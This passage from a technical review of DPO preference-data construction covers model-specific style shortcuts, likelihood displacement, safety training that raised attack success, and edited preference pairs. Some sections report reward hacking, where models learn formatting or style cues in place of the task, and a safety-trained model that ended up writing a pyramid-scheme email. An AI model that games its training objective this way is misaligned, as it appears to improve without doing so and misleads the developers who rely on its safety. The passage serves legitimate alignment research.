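If the shares are 70 and 30 per cent, the rule is right 70 per cent of the time without any information about quality. The proof assumes that the two models write independently. Jiang and colleagues blame weak correlations on this lack of "mutual visibility". A bias can also be hidden in the totals for the whole dataset. If the first model uses more headings than the second for mathematics and fewer for programming, the overall shares may be equal, but the model being trained receives the prompt and can learn both habits.

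Curci and colleagues measured these biases. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82 per cent of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In a dataset with many source models and a judge, the figures were 55 per cent and 64 characters. But length can't fully explain why training on a single pair of models gave poor results. With two pairs of OLMo 2 models, the chosen response was longer slightly less than half the time, and training on their responses did not work well either.

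To look for other cues, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the chosen answers to school mathematics problems from 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, but not length. The chance that the classifier ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one was 83 per cent for one pair of generators and 100 per cent for another, where formatting alone completely separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

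During DPO, models also learned to rank the training pairs much more accurately when the data came from a single pair of generators, but their benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning the model scores well on the training objective without getting better at the task. This assumes that the quality gap was the same in both datasets, but they had regenerated the responses with different models, and a wider gap would also make pairs easier to rank. They also didn't retrain after removing the formatting differences, which they considered impractical for such a varied dataset. The evidence that shortcuts were available is therefore stronger than the evidence that they caused the poor results.

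A student model can pick up a generator's style even when that style isn't visible in any single response. Blank and colleagues, who traced the rise in sycophancy in Olmo 3 to its preference pairs, trained 15 further models on responses from different pairs of generators. The ratio between the two generators' own rates of sycophancy accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in sycophancy between the students. Yet in the Olmo 3 pairs, as rated by a judge model, the chosen responses agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the effect.

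Sycophancy got worse as Blank and colleagues trained on more randomly selected pairs, following a curve much like the one for learning the preferences themselves. It reached the level of the released DPO model only after at least 75,000 pairs. A tendency too weak to detect in one pair still adds up over many pairs if it is always in the same direction.

### Safety training on responses from several models

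The clearest case of practical harm concerns safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained them with DPO on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. In one version, GPT-4o wrote each chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. In a second, the model being trained wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. In a third, the reward model picked from the responses of 11 models, and a fourth used the dataset's original human-labelled pairs.

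GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each trained model's replies to 100 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of replies that scored 5.

| Model | GPT-4o over own response | Best and worst from 11 models | Original human-labelled pairs | Best and worst of own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
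| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66 | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66 | 39 | 41 | 29 |
| Average | 54 | 22 | 26 | 14 |

Every model was much safer after learning from its own ranked responses than from GPT-4o's. When the researchers built pairs in the same ways from ordinary prompts, the choice of method made almost no difference on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The full table of safety results omits the models before DPO, so it isn't clear whether the GPT-4o pairs made them less safe or failed to make them safer.

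Wang and colleagues blame the use of several models, but the two main versions also differ in how the chosen response was picked. A reward model compared the responses in one version, while GPT-4o's response was always the chosen one in the other. The 11-model version helps separate these two factors. Its sources are even more varied, yet its average attack success rate is 32 points lower than the GPT-4o version's. That difference is four-fifths of the gap between the GPT-4o version and the version built from the models' own responses. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from letting the source decide the label, and a smaller part from mixing sources.

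In the best version, too, the model sampled each response separately, without reference to the other. Jiang and colleagues identified this independence as the root of the problem, but it was the same in all of these datasets. The datasets differed in whether the two responses came from different writers and whether the label could be predicted from the writer.

The training records are consistent with the model taking a shortcut by recognising GPT-4o's style. With GPT-4o's responses, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there. With the model's own responses, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A near-zero loss also nearly stops further learning, because once the loss on a pair has fallen to 0.01, the pair's gradient weight is about 0.01, a fiftieth of its starting value. If the model can tell the two responses apart by style, it reaches that point before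 it has learned much about which requests to refuse.

Wang and colleagues next trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses (labelled 1) from rejected ones (labelled 0). Its scores for the GPT-4o pairs clustered at 1 and 0 with almost no overlap, but its scores for the models' own ranked responses overlapped considerably. Across all six models and the different kinds of data, attack success was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. The researchers suggest that very easy pairs contain superficial cues, while very hard ones contain too little information about safety.

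This test measures how easily a classifier can separate the responses, but not whether it separates them by style or by safety. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions are also easy to tell apart, and the developer wants the model to learn that difference.

The researchers tried to identify the cue by removing three candidates from a related dataset, in which the chosen responses were the human-preferred ones from the original data and the rejected responses were the model's own. The attack success rate was initially 51 per cent. It became 49 per cent when they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60 per cent when they stripped out formatting marks, and 53 per cent when they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, the changes to 49 and 53 per cent are well within chance. If there was a shortcut, it was some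 other feature, or a combination of features that no single correction removed.

### Correcting for a known shortcut

Length has received the most attention of any shortcut, partly because it is easy to measure. After Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, its answers were 79 per cent longer than before. Checking the training pairs can miss the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on responses that the trained model writes. Correcting for length doesn't necessarily correct for other shortcuts. *BA-DPO* (2026), which adjusts the loss for biases that a developer names in advance, found that a correction for length left the bias on a second attribute in place.

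Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which they define as pairs of equally good responses that differ strongly in the irrelevant features, with labels assigned at random. On average, these pairs push the implicit margin towards zero, and the model can keep it there only by giving those features no weight. In the hotel experiment, adding ties raised accuracy from 64 to 87 per cent when the correlation was reversed. Accuracy on data like the training set stayed at 92 per cent, so testing only on such data would not have shown the benefit.

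This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that ties made ordinary DPO worse. But they selected ties only for similar scores, not for a strong contrast in a misleading feature, and they didn't test the models on data where a shortcut no longer worked.

The choice of ties matters too. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) inserted emojis into pairs from a safety dataset so that the safe response usually had more of them. They made ties by copying the safe response without its emojis. A trained model that strongly prefers one version must be relying on the emojis, so they selected the ties with the largest implicit margins. On pairs where the safe response usually had fewer emojis, a model trained with 500 of these ties picked the safe response 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a model trained with 500 random ties. The method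 depends on knowing which feature to change, and nobody has yet identified that feature in the safety experiments by Wang and colleagues.

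## When the two responses are too alike

Making the two responses in a pair more alike removes irrelevant differences, but in the earlier worked example it also shrank the wanted difference. Training on similar responses can also make the chosen response less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the implicit margin, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log probability falls more. With β = 0.1, lowering the chosen response's log probability by 3 and the rejected one's by 9 gives a margin of 0.6, the same as in the earlier example, where the chosen response's log probability rose by 3.

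*Smaug* (Arka Pal and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first papers to report that the chosen response's probability can fall during preference optimisation, and suggested that small edit distances between the two responses were the cause. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall *likelihood displacement*.

### How both probabilities can fall

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so that a training step moves the parameters along $g = g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, the step changes each log probability by the inner product of that response's own gradient with the step:

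$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is the learning rate times β times the pair's weight, all of which are positive. Subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's change gives $C\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$, so the margin never shrinks. Each response's own change depends on the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$, which is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. The changes below are in units of $C$.

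| Squared length, chosen | Squared length, rejected | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The first row is what a developer wants. In the second, the inner product exceeds the squared length of the chosen gradient, so both responses become less likely. In the third, it exceeds the squared length of the rejected gradient, so both become more likely, which is a problem if the rejected response is dangerous. The chosen response can't become less likely while the rejected one becomes more likely, because an inner product can't exceed the squared lengths of both vectors.

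The chosen response loses probability only when the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one and the angle between them is small enough. If the two gradients have the same length, their inner product can't exceed either squared length, however similar the responses are. If the chosen gradient has length 2 and the rejected gradient has length 3, the cosine of the angle must be above 2/3. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often the longer one, which would explain why the two probabilities so often fall together. Both fell, for example, when they used DPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts.

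Pal and colleagues' remedy, called DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$m_{\text{DPOP}} = m - \lambda \max\big(0, -s(y_w)\big)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, the margin for the model that lowered the chosen response by 3 and the rejected one by 9 falls from 0.6 to −0.9, and its loss rises from 0.44 to 1.24.

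While the penalty is active, the chosen gradient has more weight than the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues show that anything that makes it easier for the chosen response's probability to rise also makes it harder for the rejected one's to fall. In the second row of the table, the chosen response becomes more likely if its gradient has more than 1.25 times the weight of the rejected one, but the rejected response becomes less likely only if the ratio is below 1.8. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the ratio is 6, so both responses become more likely until the chosen one is back at its original probability. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length instead. The ratio is then 1.5 in this example, and in every case it stays within the range where the chosen response doesn't become less likely and the rejected one doesn't become more likely.

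### Shared words and differing words

The inner product of the two gradients is a sum of contributions from every pair of tokens, one from each response. Yuan and colleagues study these contributions in simplified models. If each response is a single token and training changes only the model's last layer, the inner product is negative, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of the others. Training then makes the chosen token more likely and the rejected token less likely.

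Suppose two sentences differ by one word in the middle. The updates from the shared opening cancel, as before. At the differing word, training raises the probability of the chosen option. The words after it are the same in both sentences but follow slightly different contexts. Training raises the probability of each of these words in the chosen sentence and lowers it in the rejected one, and these updates interfere because the contexts are so similar.

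Which push is stronger depends on whether the model gives the shared word a higher probability after the chosen word or after the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues, following Pal and colleagues, assume the probability is higher after the chosen word. Gradients are shorter for words the model already predicts with high probability, so under that assumption the chosen gradient is the shorter one, as in the second row of the table.

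For example, suppose the next shared word has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.7 after the rejected one, and has only one alternative. If a training step adjusts the model's scores for the two options in the same way in both contexts, the squared lengths are 0.02 and 0.18 and the inner product is 0.06. The shared word's log probability changes by −0.04 in the chosen response and −0.12 in the rejected one. If the two differing words were equally likely at first, the chosen word's log probability rises by 1. About 25 shared words like this would cancel that gain, if we ignore interactions between positions.

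With the probabilities swapped, the shared word gains 0.12 in the chosen response and 0.04 in the rejected one. Shared wording makes the two probabilities move together, but it doesn't by itself determine whether they rise or fall.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative". In others, these words began a short phrase ("Positive sentiment") or a longer one ("Positive sentiment based on my judgement"). The probability of the chosen response rose only in the single-word dataset, and it fell further with the longer phrase than with the shorter one. In a related pair of full sentences, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words were almost parallel.

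The theory correctly predicted how the three datasets would rank, but it got the direction of change wrong for the datasets with short and long endings. In both, the measured inner product was too small for the formula to predict a fall in the chosen response's probability, yet the probability fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. They also propose a loss that compares only the tokens that distinguish the two responses, so that shared tokens no longer interfere.

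### Where the lost probability goes

When the chosen response loses probability, other responses must gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They showed that both can happen with one prompt and one-word responses. The prompt asked whether the model would make a certain statement. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

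Razin and colleagues explain this through the model's last layer, which stores a vector for each token and scores the token by the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training pushes the internal state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may have little to do with the chosen token. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a length of 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. Yuan and colleagues' single-token model predicted no displacement because it held the internal state fixed, which rules out this mechanism.

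Razin and colleagues report the largest drop between any two points in training, and some of these drops were temporary. In the OLMo-1B runs, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after 5 steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at one stage, but by step 100 it was far higher than at the start. These runs repeated a single pair 100 times. Ordinary DPO may use each pair only once, so it can easily stop during a temporary drop.

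### The CHES score and a failure in safety training

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\ \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^w_k \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the model's internal state just before it predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h^l_k$ is the same for the rejected response. Like Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen response to become less likely, the score is an inner product minus the squared length for the chosen response, but it uses internal states instead of gradients. It takes much less compute because it only requires running the model once over the data. In the exact theoretical expression, each term has its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive and set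 them all to 1.

They tested the score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES score and trained separately on five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. On UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Ranking the pairs by edit distance barely predicted these changes.

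The comparison with edit distance is weaker evidence against Pal and colleagues' explanation than it seems. UltraFeedback contains few nearly identical pairs, and in Jiang and colleagues' grouping of the dataset, even the closest sixth of pairs differed in more than half of their text. The CHES score also depends strongly on length. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99 per cent of the inner products between internal states of different responses were positive, so longer responses add more positive terms. If all the internal states were the same vector of length 1, the score would be $n_w(n_l - n_w)$, where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in tokens. It would then be positive whenever the rejected response was longer and contain no information about similarity.

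The examples Razin and colleagues give fit this pattern. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B has a chosen response of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected one is a 16-token fragment with no recipe. The raw score therefore predicts displacement well but only partly measures similarity.

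For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that corrects for length. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most dangerous requests, to refuse more often. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than answers that complied. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them.

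DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. One training prompt asked for an email to persuade retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Its pair consisted of two slightly different refusals from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but after training on all the pairs, the model wrote the email.

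Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, about 18 pairs for each model. With these pairs, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Adding a loss term that rewards the model for imitating the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

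The log probabilities of the chosen responses changed quite differently:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with the imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering improved the models' behaviour even though the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability. Likelihood displacement is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself, because the harm depends on whether the probability moves to other refusals or to answers that comply.

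Filtering also changed the mix of pairs. Low-scoring pairs usually contained one refusal and one compliant answer, which is the wanted difference, while high-scoring pairs tended to contain two responses of the same kind. Two refusals have almost no wanted difference between them, so the experiment doesn't separate the danger of similar responses from the danger of comparing two equally safe ones. The main comparison also doesn't include a random selection of about 18 pairs, which would show how much of the improvement came from training less.

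### Similar responses in different pairs

A training step on a batch can lower a chosen response even when the two responses in each pair are quite distinct. For pair $i$ in a batch, the change in the chosen response is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi\big(y_w^{(i)}\big) \approx \eta\beta \sum_j w_j \big\langle g_w^{(i)}, g^{(j)} \big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, and $w_j$ and $g^{(j)}$ are the weight and gradient difference of pair $j$. The sum includes the pair's own contribution and one from every other pair. Suppose a batch has 64 equally weighted pairs, the pair's own inner product is +3, and each of the other 63 is −0.05. The others add up to −3.15, and the chosen response becomes slightly less likely.

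Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect with 64 prompts in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. For each prompt, GPT-4o supplied a chosen response, a rejected one and an unrelated one, and the researchers edited the chosen response by hand to produce a close paraphrase. When they trained for one step on each chosen-rejected pair separately, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the unrelated one hardly changed. The paraphrase, which was not in the training data, also became more likely. But when they trained for one step on all the pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

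Kim and colleagues attribute this to "semantic spillover effects", meaning that training on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs. The paraphrases are good evidence that such effects exist. The batch result is harder to interpret, because the update that Kim and colleagues describe adds the 64 gradients instead of averaging them. With the same learning rate, that step could be much longer than the single-pair steps, and a long step can lower the probability of a response that a short one would have raised. If spillover is the main cause, filtering each pair separately by how similar its two responses are will miss part of the problem.

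### Wrong answers from smaller models

The strongest recent evidence against close pairs comes from programming experiments that Cai and colleagues published in October 2026. They challenge the common assumption that the student's own mistakes make the best rejected responses, because those are the mistakes it needs to stop making.

The students were Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate correct programs written by GPT-4o, then was trained with DPO on about 24,000 new problems. The chosen response was always a correct GPT-4o program, and the rejected one always failed at least one test. Only the model that wrote the rejected program varied. The table shows the percentage of sampled programs that were correct on 5,000 held-out problems, with four samples per problem. For comparison, the third column gives the result of further imitation training on the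 chosen programs alone.

| Student | Before DPO | Chosen programs only | Rejected programs from smaller Qwen models | Rejected programs from the original student | Rejected programs from the fine-tuned student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

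Rejected programs from every smaller model, including one with 0.5 billion parameters, worked better for training than the student's own. Students with 7 to 32 billion parameters did worse when trained with their own rejected programs than with none at all. When the 14-billion-parameter student was trained with a mix of its own rejected programs and those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its score rose steadily from 59.73 to 63.28 per cent as the Llama model's share grew from 0 to 100 per cent.

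The gap is much smaller on other measures. When the models always picked the most likely next token instead of sampling, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 63.3 per cent after training on mistakes made by its own fine-tuned version, and between 63.6 and 64.4 per cent after training on those of smaller Qwen models. The share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts was 73.7 per cent with its own mistakes and between 73.1 and 74.0 per cent with those of the smaller models. Training on its own mistakes seems mainly to have made the student's samples less reliable, with little effect on which problems it could solve. This may be because the student already gives these responses a high probability, so lowering it spreads probability over text it would rarely have produced.

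The advantage was also less consistent in mathematics. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the 72-billion-parameter student did slightly better with its own wrong answers than with wrong answers from three of the four smaller Qwen models.

Cai and colleagues next broke the link between the two responses in each pair. They moved each rejected program to a different problem, renamed its main function to match, and kept it only if it failed the new problem's tests. They also shuffled the tokens of these programs so they were no longer valid code, and compared both versions with random text of the same length.

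| Student | Random text | Shuffled code | Programs for other problems | Programs for the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 57.4 | 57.9 | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |

When the rejected responses were programs for other problems, students kept about half or more of the advantage over random text at every size. For the three larger students, random text was hardly better than training on the chosen programs alone, so the contrast needs to involve code. But a wrong program can be useful even when it is unrelated to the correct one it is paired with. This contradicts the strong version of the argument about weak correlation, which holds that students learn little from a pair unless its responses are closely related. Students probably learn whatever difference recurs across pairs, as they do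 when they learn shortcuts, but here that difference separates good code from bad.

Cai and colleagues think smaller models help because their programs have a lower probability under the student model. To test this, they sampled eight wrong programs per problem from each of five models and selected those with a low or a high probability under the 14-billion-parameter student's reference model. They matched the selected programs on length and the share of tests passed. The less likely programs gave better results for all five sources, by 0.45 to 1.26 points. Each difference is small, since a score near 60 per cent on 5,000 problems has a standard error of up to 0.7 points, but chance is unlikely to explain an improvement across all five sources.

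Probability under the reference model can't be the whole explanation. The less likely programs from the original 14-billion-parameter model had an average log probability of −0.36 per token, and the more likely ones from the 7-billion-parameter model had −0.18. If low probability were all that mattered, the first set should have worked better, but it gave 59.9 per cent and the second gave 61.5. Something else makes the student's own mistakes poor training data. Perhaps they contain too few of the consistent faults found in smaller models' code.

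This selection varied how close the rejected program was to the reference model, but Cai and colleagues did not separately vary how close it was to the chosen program. The two kinds of closeness are probably correlated here, because the student had just learned to imitate GPT-4o and its wrong programs would tend to resemble GPT-4o's correct ones. But the models wrote all these programs independently. A wrong program made by changing one line of the correct one would be much closer to it, and the developer would control the difference. The results are strong evidence against using a model's own near misses, but weaker evidence against using pairs deliberately made similar.

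Likelihood displacement doesn't explain the results either. On a fixed set of 512 problems, the chosen programs became less likely whichever source the rejected programs came from. Their log probability fell by 10.2 when the rejected ones came from the 3-billion-parameter model, which was among the most useful sources, and by only 6.8 when they came from the fine-tuned student, which was the least useful source for sampled accuracy.

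Cai and colleagues also tried RC-DPO, which Wei Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026. It rebalances the chosen and rejected gradients by their lengths, much as Yuan and colleagues had suggested. With RC-DPO and rejected programs from the 3-billion-parameter model, the chosen program's probability held and the rejected program's fell in 18.6 per cent of pairs, up from 12.5 per cent. The student's accuracy without sampling was 64.3 per cent with either method.

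## Rewriting one response to make a closer pair

A developer can edit one response to produce the other instead of searching for two that happen to be related. The two responses then differ only where the editor changed something. In most experiments the editor is a language model much stronger than the one being trained, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the closeness of the pair and how much from the editor's ability.

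### Editing the rejected response

Jiang and colleagues call their method BMC, for "bridging and modelling correlations". Starting from an ordinary preference pair, they give GPT-4 the prompt and both responses, and ask it to improve the rejected response with as few changes as possible, using the chosen one as a guide. The edited text replaces the original chosen response, and the unedited text remains the rejected one.

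Suppose the prompt asks for the largest planet. The chosen response is "Jupiter, which outweighs all the others combined", and the rejected one is "The largest planet in the Solar System is Saturn." GPT-4 might correct the rejected response to "The largest planet in the Solar System is Jupiter." The original two responses differ in wording, structure and detail as well as accuracy, but the corrected response differs from the rejected one by only one word.

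Real edits were much less tidy and left about half the text different. Jiang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance. Editing reduced the distance from 0.57 to 0.45 in the closest group and from 0.76 to 0.61 in the fourth. Training on the edited pairs still gave a higher length-controlled win rate than training on the original pairs in every group.

The edited pairs in the third group were 0.56 apart and gave a win rate of 12.5 per cent. At almost the same distance, 0.57, the unedited pairs in the closest group gave 7.7 per cent. Closeness can't explain that gap of almost five percentage points. Either the editor left more useful differences between the responses, or the editor's text was better.

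### Extra weight for the words that differ

The second part of BMC changes the loss. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probability changes of all the tokens in a response. BMC multiplies each token's change by a weight before adding them up:

$$\lambda_t = \begin{cases} 1 + \min(1/p_t,\ \delta) & \text{if the token differs between the responses} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model being trained currently gives the token, and δ is a cap. An edit-distance algorithm finds the tokens that differ. Since $1/p_t$ is never below 1, each of these tokens gets a weight between 2 and $1 + \delta$. The training program treats the weights as constants when it calculates the gradient. The extra computation lengthens training by less than 1 per cent.

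In the planet example, suppose the cap δ is 3 and each planet's name is one token. If the model gives "Jupiter" a probability of 0.5, its weight is 1 + 2 = 3. If it gives "Saturn" a probability of 0.2, then $1/p_t$ is 5, the cap reduces this to 3, and the weight is 1 + 3 = 4. Suppose the log probability of "Jupiter" has risen by 0.2 since training began and that of "Saturn" has fallen by 0.3. With β = 0.05, the implicit margin is 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.025 under ordinary DPO and 0.05 × (3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.09 under BMC.

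Jiang and colleagues give more weight to low-probability tokens in both responses. In the chosen response, a low probability means that the model hasn't yet learned the word. In the rejected response, they found that the first token of a wrong passage usually has a low probability, and the following tokens a higher one because they continue what the first began. They therefore put the heaviest penalty on the start of a mistake, rather than on the errors the model makes most confidently. But if the aim is to remove the model's common mistakes, this weighting is the wrong way round, because with δ = 3 a wrong word to which the model gives a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of about 2.05, while one it would hardly ever write gets 4.

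The table shows the two parts of the method separately. The first two columns give average accuracy for Llama-2-7B, and the other columns give results for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 17.6 |
| New weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
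| Edited pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.8 | 18.1 |

Edited pairs helped more than new weights in three of the five columns. In question answering, using both seems to add more than the sum of their separate gains (3.8 points against 3.3), but this depends on one test of 500 questions. On the other three tests, the combined gain is slightly less than the sum.

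On AlpacaEval, edited pairs alone raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.6 points but lowered the raw one slightly, because the model's answers became about a quarter shorter. Winning about as often with shorter answers is an improvement, since DPO had made them too long, but it doesn't show that their content got better. Edited pairs also added only 0.6 points when Jiang and colleagues applied the whole method to SimPO. This variant of DPO already corrects for length by dividing each response's log probability by its length, so the editing had less to fix.

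The evidence from other models is stronger. For Mistral-7B, edited pairs alone raised the Arena-Hard score, which has no length correction, from 13.6 to 15.9. For Qwen2.5-14B, the whole method raised the Arena-Hard score from 33.6 to 40.9 and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 36.3 to 45.1.

A newer token-weighting method, *GAW-PO* (2026), compares gradients instead of words. It protects a token in the rejected response if lowering that token's probability would also make the chosen response, or chosen responses in general, less likely. This directly addresses the interference between shared words that Yuan and colleagues described. It can also protect a useful word that appears in only one of the two responses, which an edit-distance algorithm would mark as a difference.

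### How much comes from the editor

GPT-4 wrote part of every new chosen response in these experiments, so the trained models may have benefited from its knowledge or style rather than from closer pairs. The earlier control with a shared opening showed that closeness alone is not enough. But the remaining differences in that control were not targeted at mistakes, so we can't use it to measure how much such targeting helps.

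Changing which response GPT-4 edits gives a better test. Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4 make the chosen response worse and used the result as the rejected response, so the model in training learns to prefer a text that GPT-4 didn't improve. In the table, "guided" means that GPT-4 could see the other response while editing. All rows use the new weights, so the right baseline is the first row, not ordinary DPO.

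| Edit | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Rejected response improved, guided | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Rejected response improved, unguided | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Chosen response made worse, guided | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Chosen response made worse, unguided | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

In question answering, making the chosen response worse gave 2.1 of the 2.6 points that the full method added, so most of that gain doesn't depend on GPT-4's improvements. On AlpacaEval it gave only 1.2 points out of 4.7, and in mathematics it gave nothing. These figures probably underestimate the value of closeness. A model would learn less from a pair built on an unnatural mistake, however close the pair was, and GPT-4 is poor at imitating a weaker model's mistakes. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, its worsened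 responses scored 0.73 against the real rejected ones, while its improved responses scored 0.88 against the real chosen ones.

Results were only slightly worse with a weaker editor. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct in place of GPT-4, the scores were 64.6 in question answering, 49.4 in mathematics and 21.8 on AlpacaEval. This helps developers who don't want to pay for GPT-4, though editing all of UltraFeedback with GPT-4 cost only about $880. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct is still far stronger than the student models, so this comparison doesn't remove the editor's advantage.

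### Revising the model's own answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the editor's contribution more directly. In their method, CLAIR ("contrastive learning from AI revisions"), the model to be trained first answers a prompt. GPT-4-turbo then revises the answer. It is told to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's work, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needs no correction. The revision becomes the chosen response, and the model's answer becomes the rejected one. Unlike BMC, CLAIR needs no existing preference pair. The researchers started with 32,000 prompts and had 29,000 pairs after discarding revisions that changed the length too much.

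One of their examples shows how hard it is to keep a revision minimal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's response put the number of Paris restaurants in a table of five at two. GPT-4-turbo corrected this to three, but also added an unrelated remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

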